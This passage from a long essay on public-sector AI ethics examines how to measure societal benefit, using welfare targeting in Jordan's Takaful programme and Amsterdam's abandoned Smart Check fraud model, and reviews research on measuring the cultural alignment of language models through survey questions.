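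Consent is too weak a safeguard when a prompt discourages people from appealing. Suppose Salma once agreed to receive "personalised guidance". When she presses the button to object to the stopped pension, a window appears: "85 per cent of objections fail. Do you want to continue?" She has consented to such messages, and the figure could be accurate. Suppose 150 of last year's 1,000 objections succeeded. But 100 of the 1,000 concerned conflicting records, like hers, and 80 of those succeeded. The chance for someone in Salma's position was therefore 80 per cent, but the agency's prompt would have led her to think it was 15.

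An agency may have good reasons to discourage hopeless objections, which waste officials' time and raise false hopes. It could do so by telling her the success rate for cases like hers and what evidence would help, while making the button to object at least as easy to find as the button to give up. Because the agency is a party to the dispute and saves money if she drops it, it should not use success rates for objections in general, pictures or expressions of sympathy to talk her out of it, regardless of what she has agreed to.

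Forms can have the same effect as prompts. The guidelines give the example of a bank that requires customers to fill in a form justifying their challenge to a loan decision, which helps the reviewer and "deters customers from challenging a decision without good reason". The form would also deter people who have good reasons but write badly or are ashamed of their circumstances. Salma's form should already show the two conflicting records, so that she only has to mark which one is wrong.

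## What societal benefit means and how it is measured

Societal benefit is the good that a system does for a whole population. It is harder to check than respect for one person's dignity. An agency can check whether it respected Salma's dignity by reading her file and the replies she received, but to measure societal benefit, someone has to decide who belongs to the population and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. SDAIA asks agencies to measure benefit but doesn't specify a unit, and people from the main traditions of thought on the subject would choose different ones.

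### Four accounts

Utilitarians, beginning with Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, add up everyone's well-being and prefer whatever makes the total largest. A welfare system built on this idea would send each payment where it does the most good. That usually means the poor, since $50 matters more to someone with $200 than to someone with $5,000. But suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, a payment would raise Salma's well-being from 20 to 26, while her neighbour would use it to train for a better job, raising his well-being from 50 to 58. The system would pay the neighbour, because he would gain 8 points and Salma only 6.

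Many people find this wrong because Salma is so much worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a "priority view", on which a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. One simple way to apply it is to add up the square roots of people's well-being. The square root rises by 0.63 for Salma and 0.54 for her neighbour, so the payment goes to Salma. The square root is only one possible curve. One close enough to a straight line would give the payment to the neighbour, and one that bends more sharply would favour Salma even if she gained much less.

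Catholic social teaching, the tradition to which *Magnifica Humanitas* belongs, uses the idea of the common good, which the Second Vatican Council defined in 1965 as the conditions of social life that allow groups and their members to reach their own fulfilment. Many of these conditions, such as honest courts or trust between neighbours, are shared rather than divided among individuals. The good also has to reach everyone, so an agency could not make up for shutting out one group by giving more to another. On this account, a welfare system would protect Salma's ability to stay in her neighbourhood and keep her children in their school. It would also leave room for families and local associations to help, because the same teaching holds that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do. The drawback is that the common good has no common unit for weighing one benefit against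 another, so politicians can claim it for almost any policy and critics cannot use a measurement to disprove the claim.

The Islamic term maslaha means public interest or welfare as a ground of legal reasoning. Al-Ghazali, a Persian jurist and theologian who died in 1111, defined it by what the law exists to protect, not by what people want. He listed five such things: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. For a welfare agency, life would cover food and medicine, and intellect could reasonably cover schooling. Lineage would cover a family's ability to stay together, and property would rule out reclaiming money that a claimant does not owe. To protect religion, the agency might avoid scheduling compulsory appointments during Friday prayers.

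Al-Ghazali also ranked interests as necessities, needs and improvements, so an agency that followed him would make sure everyone had food before making anyone more comfortable. He did not measure benefit only by the number of people helped. He held that people in a sinking boat may not throw one passenger overboard to save the rest, and he allowed such a sacrifice only when the whole Muslim community faced certain danger. His position is closer to that of the German judges in the hijacked-plane case than to Bentham's.

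Whichever account an agency prefers, it needs some idea of what makes a life go well. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) list health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, and note that the mix varies between cultures. They warn that an AI system that treats well-being as one quantity to maximise can become paternalistic, because people should decide for themselves how to live. A cash payment avoids some of this problem because Salma decides how to spend it.

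### Savings and satisfied users

Governments often report benefit in terms of their own costs. *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*, an article in the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, says that officials expect the UAE's programme to reduce operating costs, raise productivity and speed up services. Savings can help society if the government spends them on something useful, but an agency can also save money by passing work to the public.

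This happened to Misha'al, a father in Jordan whom researchers interviewed for Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), a report on the Jordanian cash programme Takaful. The application website loaded too slowly on his phone. He paid 2 dinars for a bus to a stationery shop about 35 kilometres away, 3 dinars for the shop to submit his form, and later 3.50 dinars to withdraw the money. Of his first 101 dinars he kept 92.50. The World Bank, which helped finance Takaful, told Human Rights Watch that 99.7 per cent of the funds in a related emergency project went directly to recipients. Both figures can be right, because the Bank's figure leaves out what recipients spend to apply and to turn the payment into cash. (The Bank acknowledged the withdrawal fees and said it was looking for a remedy.)

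User satisfaction has a different weakness, since only users can report it. Suppose 1,000 widows qualify for a benefit, 400 manage to apply, and 360 of those are satisfied. The agency can announce 90 per cent satisfaction although 600 widows got nothing. Satisfied users may also have received something that harms others, as when a chatbot told New York employers they could keep their waiters' tips. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, adds that technology companies treat clicks and viewing time as signs of what people value, when these mostly record impulses. A government that counts chatbot sessions makes the same mistake. Salma might open five sessions in a week because the first four did not help her.

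### From a benefit to a target

Suppose a ministry decides that its new income-support system should reduce hardship among families. Before anyone can build or test the system, the ministry must make four decisions, each of which can change who gets money.

An agency measuring societal benefit must decide whom to count, including whether to count foreign residents. People who never apply will be missing unless someone looks for them. The agency must also choose a period, since a payment that keeps a child in school costs money this year but may bring benefits fifteen years later. It then needs to set weights, such as whether lifting one family out of hunger is worth more than making three families slightly more comfortable. Finally, because databases don't record hardship directly, it must choose a proxy, such as declared income or electricity use.

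A proxy measure causes the most trouble once people's money or careers depend on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. If a ministry rewards offices for deciding 90 per cent of claims within five days, the easiest way to comply is to refuse incomplete claims on the fourth day. This would improve the figure but leave families with missing documents worse off. An agency can limit the damage by also tracking a figure that this trick makes worse, such as the share of refused applicants who qualify when they reapply.

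### Speed as a measure of ministers

The UAE government will assess its ministers partly on how fast they adopt agentic AI. This is defensible because officials have many reasons to put off change, and a deadline stops pilot projects from continuing indefinitely. Delay also keeps people waiting for services, which reports rarely record. If 50,000 people a year wait ten days for a permit that an agent could issue in one, each year of delay adds 450,000 days to their combined waiting time. Speed is also much easier to observe than well-being, so ministers have little room to dispute whether they met the target.

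But speed of adoption measures what the government installs, not what residents get from it. A minister can score well by automating whatever is easiest, however few people use it. Harm from a bad system may also appear only after the assessment. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and anyone assessing it after two would probably have praised the savings.

The government has the means to measure benefit better. Its existing performance system already tracks more than 150 million data points a month, according to Middle East AI News. At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a policy under which agencies collect data once and share it, so the government could count how many documents people no longer have to supply. It could also count a service as converted only if an independent sample over six months showed that eligible people got what they asked for at least as often as before. It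 is unclear whether a poor result in the promised impact assessments would lower a minister's mark.

### Two rules for 200 payments

Better measures would still leave some choices open, as an invented example shows. A town has 1,000 households and enough money to support 200 of them. Exactly 200 are poor, and 60 of the poor households belong to an ethnic minority. The town cannot observe poverty directly, so it tests two formulas on a sample that researchers have studied closely. Scaled up to the whole town, the results are:

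| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Poor households reached, of 200 | 150 (75%) | 140 (70%) |
| Minority poor reached, of 60 | 20 (33%) | 42 (70%) |
| Majority poor reached, of 140 | 130 (93%) | 98 (70%) |
| Payments to households that are not poor | 50 | 60 |

If the town moves from Rule A to Rule B, 22 more poor minority households receive support, 32 fewer poor majority households do, and 10 more payments go to people who don't need them.

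On the summed account, Rule A is better as long as a payment does every poor household the same amount of good. Rule B is better only if minority households gain at least 45 per cent more from each payment (32 divided by 22), ignoring the small gain to households that are not poor. They might gain that much more if they are poorer than the others or have no relatives to borrow from.

Giving priority to the worst off makes Rule B easier to justify but does not guarantee that it wins, because the extra weight depends on how poor a household is, not on whether it belongs to a minority. If all 200 households are equally poor, Rule A still wins because it reaches more of them. If the minority households are much poorer and the town counts a gain to them double, the 22 households count as 44, which is more than 32, so Rule B wins.

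Rule B probably serves the common good better. A town that supports 93 per cent of one group's poor and 33 per cent of another's gives the second group good reason to feel that the town is not theirs. That damages the conditions of shared life even if no individual payment was unfair. A Catholic defender of Rule A could answer that each of the ten extra poor families it reaches also matters, and that the town could ask minority associations to find the people the formula misses.

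Under maslaha, the town would first ask what the households lack. If all of them are short of food, life is at stake for everyone, and Rule A protects more people. If the minority households are hungry while the majority poor can eat but struggle with rent, Rule B is better because necessities come before needs. Some jurists might also object that a rule that misses most of one group hardly serves the *public* interest, and al-Ghazali's list does not settle that objection.

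A survey could help with part of this by measuring how poor each group is and what a payment changes. It could not establish that a gain to the poorest should count double, that reaching both groups at the same rate is worth reaching ten fewer poor families, or which groups the town should compare. Rule B treats the minority and the majority alike, but it might serve widows or people in outlying villages badly.

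Asking the public does not get around the problem. If the 200 poor households voted, and each chose the rule that gave it the better chance of a payment, Rule A would win by 140 votes to 60. Nowak raises a similar worry about software that learns from people's preferences, because averaging the views of different groups can put an option that harms a minority at the top. He also argues that the choice of criteria is a moral one and not a calculation. (If the law forbids Rule A as discrimination, of course, its larger total cannot save it.)

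Both rules are more accurate than most real ones. Nowak cites a review of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, in which every scheme missed at least 44 per cent of the people it was meant to reach. Rule A misses 25 per cent and Rule B misses 30 per cent. If a town's formula misses half the poor, improving the formula or finding more money might do more good than debating which poor people it should miss.

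### Takaful: estimating need in Jordan

Jordan launched Takaful in 2019 with World Bank support, and in 2022 merged it with another benefit into the Unified Cash Transfer programme. The National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, draws on records from 37 government bodies. It removes applicants who do not meet basic conditions, uses 57 indicators to estimate how poor the others are, and pays the poorest first until the places run out. According to Human Rights Watch, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022.

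Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, set out the calculation, which economists call a proxy means test:

1. A statistical model predicts the household's monthly income from characteristics such as its size, location, education, health and possessions. The model comes from a household survey of 2017/18.
2. The fund takes either this prediction or the income the household declared, whichever is *higher*.
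3. It divides the result by the number of people in the household.
4. Households at or below 119.2 dinars per person qualify, unless one of eleven further filters excludes them.

Suppose a family of five declares an income of 450 dinars and the model predicts 650. The formula uses the higher figure, which is 130 dinars per person, so the family gets nothing, although it declared only 90 per person. Using the higher figure catches people who hide income, but it never helps an honest family whose income the model overestimates.

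The threshold reflected the fund's budget as well as need. The fund lowered it from 123 dinars partly because money was short, so a family at 121 dinars lost its place without becoming any richer. Jordan's official poverty rate rose from 15.7 per cent in 2018 to 24.1 per cent in early 2022, while the model still relied on the older survey.

Human Rights Watch carried out 70 interviews, 36 of them with Takaful applicants. The interviews show several ways the formula can fail, but not how often it does. The formula treats high electricity use as a sign of wealth, although poor families often live in badly insulated flats with old appliances. Owning an old car also lowers a family's chances of qualifying. In Burbaita, a poor southern village, people need vehicles to fetch water. They had few other options, so one resident had six or seven of his neighbours' cars registered in his own name so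 that they could qualify, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

Some applicants entered false data because the form seemed to require it. Several said the website rejected their applications if their living costs exceeded their income. A man who had lost his job at a pharmacy declared 300 dinars of income he did not earn to get past the error message. The fund replied that costs could exceed income by about 20 per cent, and that it had set the limit after many applicants declared high costs and no income.

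The most serious problem was that the formula counted only the Jordanian citizens in a household. Jordanian women, unlike men, generally cannot pass their citizenship to a foreign spouse or their children. Human Rights Watch describes "Fatima", who had an Egyptian husband, four children and a family income of 300 dinars. For six people, that is 50 dinars each, far below the threshold, but counting only Fatima raises the figure to 300, far above it. The fund rejected her three times and never told her why, so she may have failed on other grounds as well. A better income model would not have helped her, because the fund was dividing by the wrong number of people.

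The fund replied that it automatically excludes a family only for owning a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars, and that about a quarter of recipients own cars. It added that the Zakat fund, an Islamic charity programme, helps families of any nationality. Human Rights Watch considers that programme too small to fill the gap.

The World Bank defended Takaful as one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes. Its *Jordan National Aid Fund NAF Cash Transfer Program Fact Sheet* estimates that in 2021 the programme cut poverty by 1.4 percentage points and inequality by 0.7, more than any other item in the budget. The Bank has a stake in the programme's success, but a transfer that goes mostly to poor families can easily have this effect even if it misses many other poor families.

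Janz and Nimeh, who worked with the fund and one of whom also has a World Bank affiliation, compared households just below the threshold with households just above it over two years. Recipient households were 37 percentage points more likely to have all their children enrolled in school and 27 points more likely to have an employed head of household. Yet their reported income per person, excluding the transfer, was about a third lower. When the researchers instead compared recipients with similar families further from the threshold, the schooling gain was about 19 points. None of these figures is firm, because the school records are not always up to date and the income result did not hold in every test. The researchers also could not measure consumption, which Jordan uses to define poverty. On this evidence, someone who cares most about schooling would call the programme a success, but someone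 who wants families to earn their own way out of poverty would not.

In the same study, only about 2.5 per cent of households that ranked as eligible failed to receive the money, and about 1.3 per cent of those that ranked as ineligible received it. An audit that compared payments with rankings would have found almost nothing wrong, even though the ranking could leave out a family like Fatima's.

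Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to stop ranking households and instead pay universal benefits for children, disability and old age. It cites an estimate that this would cost 280 million dinars in the first year, rising to slightly more than 2 per cent of national income by 2035. The fund's budget in 2023 was 240 million, so the first year looks affordable. But universal payments would spread the money over far more people, and the poorest families might receive less than they do now unless the government kept paying them extra. Whether the change is worth it depends largely on how many poor families the formula misses, and in 2023 the fund had not published its error rates.

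The programme has grown since then. Zawya's *Jordan*, citing the fund's annual report, says that 248,912 households received monthly support in 2025, 198,868 of them in the unified programme. In 2023 the fund refused to disclose the full list of indicators and their weights, but Janz and Nimeh have since published a full model in an appendix. A new national strategy runs to 2033, according to the Economic Research Forum (2026), and Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* reports that the government expected to launch a new social registry by June 2026, half a year late. The new registry could keep the data more current, but the government would still have to decide whether to count Fatima's children.

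### Smart Check: estimating risk in Amsterdam

Takaful estimated a family's existing poverty, whereas Amsterdam tried to predict who was likely to have made serious errors in a welfare application. Caseworkers there pass suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would replace caseworkers in choosing which applications to investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes what happened next.

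The city designed the model with unusual care. It chose a type that lets people see how each factor affects the score, and limited it to 15 factors, such as a person's assets and number of past addresses. It left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic origin. Officials also defined success in writing as fewer investigations, a higher proportion of them justified, and no group facing more than its share of wrongful ones. They hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

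The last condition was a choice among competing definitions of fairness. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with serious errors in 100 applications from the first group and 50 from the second. A model catches 60 per cent of the errors in both groups and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other applications. This is fair by Amsterdam's definition, because applicants without serious errors face the same risk of being flagged in either group. But 60 of 150 flags are right in the first group (40 per cent), compared with 30 of 125 in the second (24 per cent), so an investigator who treats all flags alike will be wrong more often about flagged applicants in the second group. When serious errors are more common in one group than the other, a model cannot equalise both the risk of a wrong flag and the share of flags that are right, except in special cases.

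The model was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations. In its first test, in May 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to cases in which people with a non-Western nationality had made serious errors and more to such cases among those with a Western one. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register listed equal treatment among the model's advantages.

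In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check while caseworkers reviewed the same files. The model flagged more people than intended and was no better than the caseworkers at identifying who should be flagged. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The journalists also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not tested for.

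The investigation does not establish why the correction failed. One likely reason is that the training data covered only people whom officials had chosen to investigate. Reweighting could balance that group but could not make it resemble the people who applied next. Chance may also have contributed. With about 800 applicants of each sex and a tenth of them wrongly flagged, chance alone could fairly easily produce a gap of two percentage points. The project manager wanted another 12 months to find the cause, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

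Amsterdam's officials could see that the model had failed because they had set conditions in advance and tested the model against them on real applications. If the city had judged them by how soon the software went live, they would have had every reason to carry on. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had rejected the plan much earlier and at lower cost. It wrote in March 2022 that the plan was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

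Stopping the model did not end the bias, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The team had discovered this while building the model. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that returning to the old process was also a decision. He has a point, because the city held the software to a standard it had never applied to its staff.

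The two cases suggest different cautions. A formula for need can be reasonably good on average, and its worst errors may come from the budget and the definition of a household, which politicians control. A formula for risk is harder to justify, because it learns from past suspicion and its errors lead to people being investigated. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised the city informally, asked why it did not build software to find people who are entitled to support but have never applied. Such a system would also make mistakes, and would probably miss people who appear in few records, but a person it wrongly selected would receive an unnecessary letter rather than a visit from investigators.

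## Cultural values and whose norms a system should follow

Jordan's cash programme counted only the citizens in Fatima's household because an official rule required it. Most Jordanians may or may not think the rule is fair, and her neighbours may treat her children as Jordanian regardless. Principles requiring designers to respect "cultural values" tend not to distinguish between law, public opinion and custom, even though following each could mean treating the same family differently.

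### Values, attitudes, norms and law

Suppose Salma's elderly neighbour Amina, also a widow, asks a public-service chatbot whether she can get help at home. At least five kinds of fact could influence the reply:

| | What it is | In Amina's case | How an agency could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Something people consider important in general | Family loyalty | Ask people what matters most to them |
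| Attitude | A person's view of a particular thing | Amina dislikes the idea of a care home | Ask her |
| Social norm | A rule of conduct that members of a community expect one another to follow | A son takes in his widowed mother, and neighbours talk if he doesn't | Ask what people expect of one another, and what happens to those who do otherwise |
| Law | A rule that the state enforces | Adult children must support a parent with no income | Read the statute |
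| Behaviour | What people do | Many sons send money and visit on Fridays | Observe, or look at records |

Whether Amina qualifies should depend only on the law. The norm might still be a reason for the chatbot to describe help at home before care homes. But if the chatbot treated the norm as a fact about Amina, it would assume that a son was looking after her and might never mention help at home.

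People's behaviour is a poor guide to what they think is right. In an office where applicants often ask a relative on the staff to move their file up, nearly everyone may disapprove of the practice and still do it. Software trained on that office's past files would learn to favour applicants with relatives on the staff.

People can also misjudge what others think. The economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott reported in 2020 that most young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. A designer who asked these men what their community expected would have recorded a stricter norm than most of them believed in.

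### "Adopt, learn and follow"

The UAE Government's ethics guidelines ask developers to build systems that "adopt, learn and follow" the values and norms of the community that each system serves. The procedure that follows has four main steps:

1. Identify the norms of the specific community where the system will operate, especially those relevant to its task.
2. Document these norms and how the system addresses them.
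3. Allow for change, so that the system can adjust its norms and learn new ones, and be open about the changes.
4. Check over the system's lifetime how well it conforms, for instance by measuring how often it agrees with people on moral decisions.

The guidelines phrase most of these steps as things that organisations "could" do or "should consider".

The phrase and the steps appear almost word for word in *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), a guide from the international engineering association IEEE, so the UAE's drafters very probably took them from there. IEEE released a first draft for public comment in December 2016.

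The guide concentrates on norms for a practical reason. IEEE thought it hard to imagine software structures that correspond directly to a value such as "security" or "fairness", but engineers can write norms as obligations and prohibitions for a given setting. These may then need a number, as when "do not stand too close to people" becomes a distance for a robot to keep. For a pension chatbot, "do not embarrass a widow in front of her family" could become "leave the reason for the payment out of text messages". This fits van de Poel's hierarchy, in which norms connect a value to testable requirements.

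The UAE's steps leave out some of the IEEE guide's cautions. IEEE wants researchers from several disciplines to study the community's norms, and the result to represent vulnerable and underrepresented groups as well as the dominant one. Human rights limit which norms a system may adopt. When norms conflict, designers should find out how people rank them and record how the system ranks them. IEEE expects local laws and norms to prevail in many conflicts between a community and a manufacturer, but adds that some communities may need persuading to accept international law over racist or sexist practices.

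The UAE guidelines mention human rights and representative consultation elsewhere, but a contractor who read only the four steps might survey only the majority.

Letting a system learn new norms after launch is the riskiest step for a public service. If a welfare system learned in April the norm that brothers support their widowed sisters, it might refuse a widow's claim that it would have approved in March, even though the law had not changed. IEEE warns against letting systems learn norms without public or expert review, and accepts that designers may update the norms instead. That seems the better choice in a benefits office, since a named official can approve and date each change. A later standard, IEEE 7000, sets out how to collect and rank stakeholders' values and trace them through a design, so an auditor could at least see where a rule came from.

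### Which community?

Every step depends on knowing who "the community" is. Suppose citizens make up a tenth of a country's population, and 80 per cent of them accept a certain norm, compared with 30 per cent of foreign residents. Of every 1,000 residents, 80 citizens and 270 foreign residents accept the norm, or 35 per cent in all.

A ministry could truthfully report either that four in five citizens support the norm or that nearly two in three residents do not. If citizens use a service more than other residents do and make up 40 per cent of its users, 50 per cent of users support the norm.

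One serious argument for following citizens' norms is that citizens will live with the state's institutions all their lives, while many foreign residents expect to leave. A small national population can also reasonably fear that its customs will disappear in its own country, and public services are among the few places where it can preserve them.

But the guidelines refer to the community that a system *serves*, and a permit office serves everyone who needs a permit, including a foreign worker who dislikes how it treats him but cannot go elsewhere. Measuring acceptance only among users could be misleading, because people who find a service offensive may stop using it, which would raise acceptance among those who remain.

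The citizens' figure can also hide differences between men and women. If 95 per cent of male citizens and 65 per cent of female citizens accept the norm, and the groups are equal in size, the average is 80 per cent. For a norm about how offices treat women, the women's figure seems more relevant. People may also accept a norm without wanting the government to act on it. Someone who believes that a widow should rely on her brothers may still not want the government to telephone them.

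In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sort values into universal, national and industry, and organisational levels, each limiting the ones below it. This would stop an office from overriding national values with its own practices. The scheme does not settle who belongs to the nation, and it leaves out individuals' values.

A service for everyone can often avoid choosing between the citizens' majority and the overall majority by asking individuals what they prefer. Suppose the norm is that official letters about a family go to the husband. If the service follows the citizens' majority, 650 of the 1,000 residents live under a practice they do not accept. If it follows the overall majority and always writes to the wife, it disregards a custom that 350 people accept. Asking each adult where to send letters about their own claim would satisfy most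 people with a single question.

This works only where the service can treat people differently. It can't have separate opening hours for each applicant, and someone has to decide which holidays it observes. For shared arrangements like these, choosing the figure is a political decision, which the government should make openly and not leave to a software supplier. (A norm that harms the people who reject it raises a harder problem, which no headcount can solve.)

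### Putting surveys to models

Researchers usually measure cultural alignment, the degree to which a system's behaviour fits a community's values or norms, by giving language models opinion-poll questions. In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, published GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center with answers from people in many countries. The model they tested answered most like people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

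If 70 per cent of Jordanians answer yes to a yes-or-no question and the model outputs yes in 50 of 100 attempts, the gap is 20 percentage points. Researchers can average such gaps over many questions to measure the model's distance from Jordanian opinion, then do the same for other countries.

In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues compared several of OpenAI's GPT models with survey data and found that the models consistently favoured self-expression, but varied in how secular or traditional their values were. Telling a model which country's people to imitate reduced the bias for some countries, but for others it had no effect or made the bias worse. OpenAI has since replaced these models, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the method.

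*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a problem with relying on distance alone. When the models answered for different countries, their answers clustered near the middle of the scale on nearly all of six cultural dimensions and differed markedly from the survey data. For example, if two countries score 20 and 80 on respect for authority and a model gives them 48 and 52, it is off by 28 points for each. Those errors don't show that the 60-point difference between the countries has shrunk to 4. The study therefore also measured how far a model's answers for a country moved away from the global average.

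Developers have several ways to change a model's answers. The simplest is an instruction such as "respond as someone from Jordan would". Using the country's main language also usually helps, though there were some exceptions in the 2025 evaluation. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on selected examples, but somebody has to choose the examples and decide which answers to reward. A government can also pay for a local model, such as Jais in the UAE or ALLaM in Saudi Arabia.

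Local models have advantages that a values survey would not measure, such as better command of the local language and control over where the data goes. But they still reflect the people who wrote the training text and rated the answers. If those people were mostly urban graduates, a model built entirely within the country could still contain little information about Amina's village.

### How much a change of format matters

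*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether such measurements are reliable, using five of the best models available in early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The study used 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and changed only how they were presented, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the changes in presentation often moved a model's answers by more than that. So if a model's answers are reported to have become more Jordanian, the cause might only be a change in the order of the options.

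The researchers also tried a hiring task, because people's choices can reveal preferences they don't state. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, to make 600 pairs, and the models rated them. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating the letters had a very large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks (0.77 on the study's measure) and almost none on preferences about hierarchy (0.015). Ratings also changed when the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. This is less worrying, because people in those roles might reasonably want different things from a letter.

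Khan and colleagues asked whether a match on some cultural dimensions predicts a match on others. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions and tried to recover the groups from fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the results were close to chance for both human and model answers, so the difficulty lies partly in culture itself. An agency that finds its chatbot close to local opinion on authority therefore can't assume that it is also close on money or family.

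Their test of prompting by country is the most discouraging result for a government that hopes to localise a foreign model with a one-sentence prompt. Even with prompts optimised by software, the models' answers differed from people's answers on average 1.94 times as much as people's answers differed between countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the ratio was 6.14. On these questions, an agency in Jordan would typically have come closer to Jordanians' answers by using Brazilians' survey answers than by prompting a model to answer as a Jordanian.

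Khan and colleagues also tested a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When the model had to choose between saving people in two countries, it favoured some of the 11 countries tested, but when it was given a neutral option, it chose "no preference" every time. Khan and colleagues conclude that researchers should not mistake a product of the test for a deep-seated bias. That seems right for a chatbot, which can decline to compare. But a system that ranks households for a limited number of payments has no neutral option, so the forced choice may be a more realistic test of it.

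Khan and colleagues leave open the possibility of measuring cultural alignment and accept that models may be stable in narrow cases. They recommend that researchers publish their plans before a test and invite others to try to overturn the results. Newer models may be more consistent, though scores in the 2026 reading tests of *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* still depended on who translated the questions. At a minimum, a ministry that buys a "culturally aligned" model should ask the seller to repeat the test with the options reversed.

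### From a survey answer to a service

Even a stable match would predict less than buyers might hope. Suppose 60 per cent of people say adult children should pay for their parents' care, and a model gives that answer in 60 of 100 attempts. The match is perfect by the usual measure. But a public service has to give people in the same position the same answer, and if the model carried this pattern over into its advice, chance would decide which 60 of every 100 people like Amina were told to ask their children for money and which 40 were told that they need not.

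Survey questions also rarely resemble the tasks a public-sector agent performs. A person may believe strongly in family duty and still want the chatbot to tell her about home help before it mentions her sons. A model whose answers about religion closely match a population's may still answer questions about that religion's rules incorrectly.

Multiple-choice tests force a model to take a side, which a model in a public service often shouldn't do. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) put 72 two-option questions to GPT-4o and told it to answer as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. When it could only pick an option, at most 1.74 per cent of its replies for any country were unusable. When it wrote freely, for example as a guest on a radio show, between 29 and 40 per cent fitted neither option. A test that discards these replies leaves out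 much of what a chatbot would say to the public.

A survey can still be useful as a warning. If a model's answers on family matters are consistently far from local opinion, whatever the question format, testers should look closely at its replies about custody or care to see whether anything is wrong.

### Learning norms within a particular use

Bravansky and colleagues argue that developers should ask people which values matter for a particular system and let users help shape how they interact with it, rather than treat culture as a fixed set of answers to load into a model. People may act on the same value differently in different settings. The paper cites research in which marginalised communities sometimes trusted medical AI more than expected and attitudes to military AI differed sharply between countries, which a general question about trust in technology would not have revealed.

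Their experiment offers only modest support for their proposal. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the survey, GPT-4o's answers for the United States scored 0.66 when it picked an option directly and 0.71 when it reasoned first. For India, the scores were 0.58 and 0.63. The uncertainty ranges overlap for all four countries, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested only one model on one task. The better argument for their proposal is that an agency needs to know what people want from a particular form or chatbot, and asking them is more direct than inferring it from their general views on life.

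When an agency consults users about which norms a public-service system should follow, the easiest people to reach are those who already manage to use it, so the agency has to look for people who gave up. Users may also agree on something unlawful, such as faster service for locals, so the law has to limit what the system may learn from anyone.

### The anthropological objection

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, doubts that anyone can extract values from people's lives and build them into a system. In her view, people form and revise values through shared practices, so a list of values taken from surveys or behaviour leaves out what gives them meaning. She calls optimising for such a list "thin alignment". The alternative, "thick alignment", would start from what an act means to the people involved.

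She borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A quick closing of the eyelid may be a twitch, a wink, or someone making fun of another person's wink, and no one can tell which from a record of the movement alone. Her second example comes from the sociologist Marcel Mauss's work on gifts. People who receive a gift often owe something in return, but only later, because repaying at once would turn the gift into a sale.

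Benefit forms handle reciprocal gifts badly. Say Salma's cousin gives her $100 a month, and she knows she will owe him a generous present when his daughter marries. The form has a box for "other income". If she enters the money there, the agency may cut her support, though she will have to give much of it back. If she calls it a loan, she misdescribes the gift and offends her cousin. Leaving the box blank could make her look like a fraudster. A better estimate of "Jordanian values" or "Emirati values" would not solve this problem, because the form has no option for a gift that she is expected to return.

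Schmer-Galunder also objects to turning values into targets, because more of a value is not always better. Courage, for example, means responding rightly to a danger, not taking the greatest possible risk. She accepts that optimisation works well for tasks such as planning routes. She also faults anthropologists, who often classified peoples for colonial administrators.

Her case is weaker as advice to a benefits office. Anthropological fieldwork takes one to three years, and she calls it impractical as a remedy. An agency that has to pay 50,000 families next month needs categories, and any category leaves something out. Categories also protect people, because an official who is free to interpret each family's circumstances could also favour his friends. A fixed rule that ignores family gifts below, say, $150 a month would be crude, but it would treat Salma and her neighbour the same, and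 neither would have to explain a cousin's gifts.

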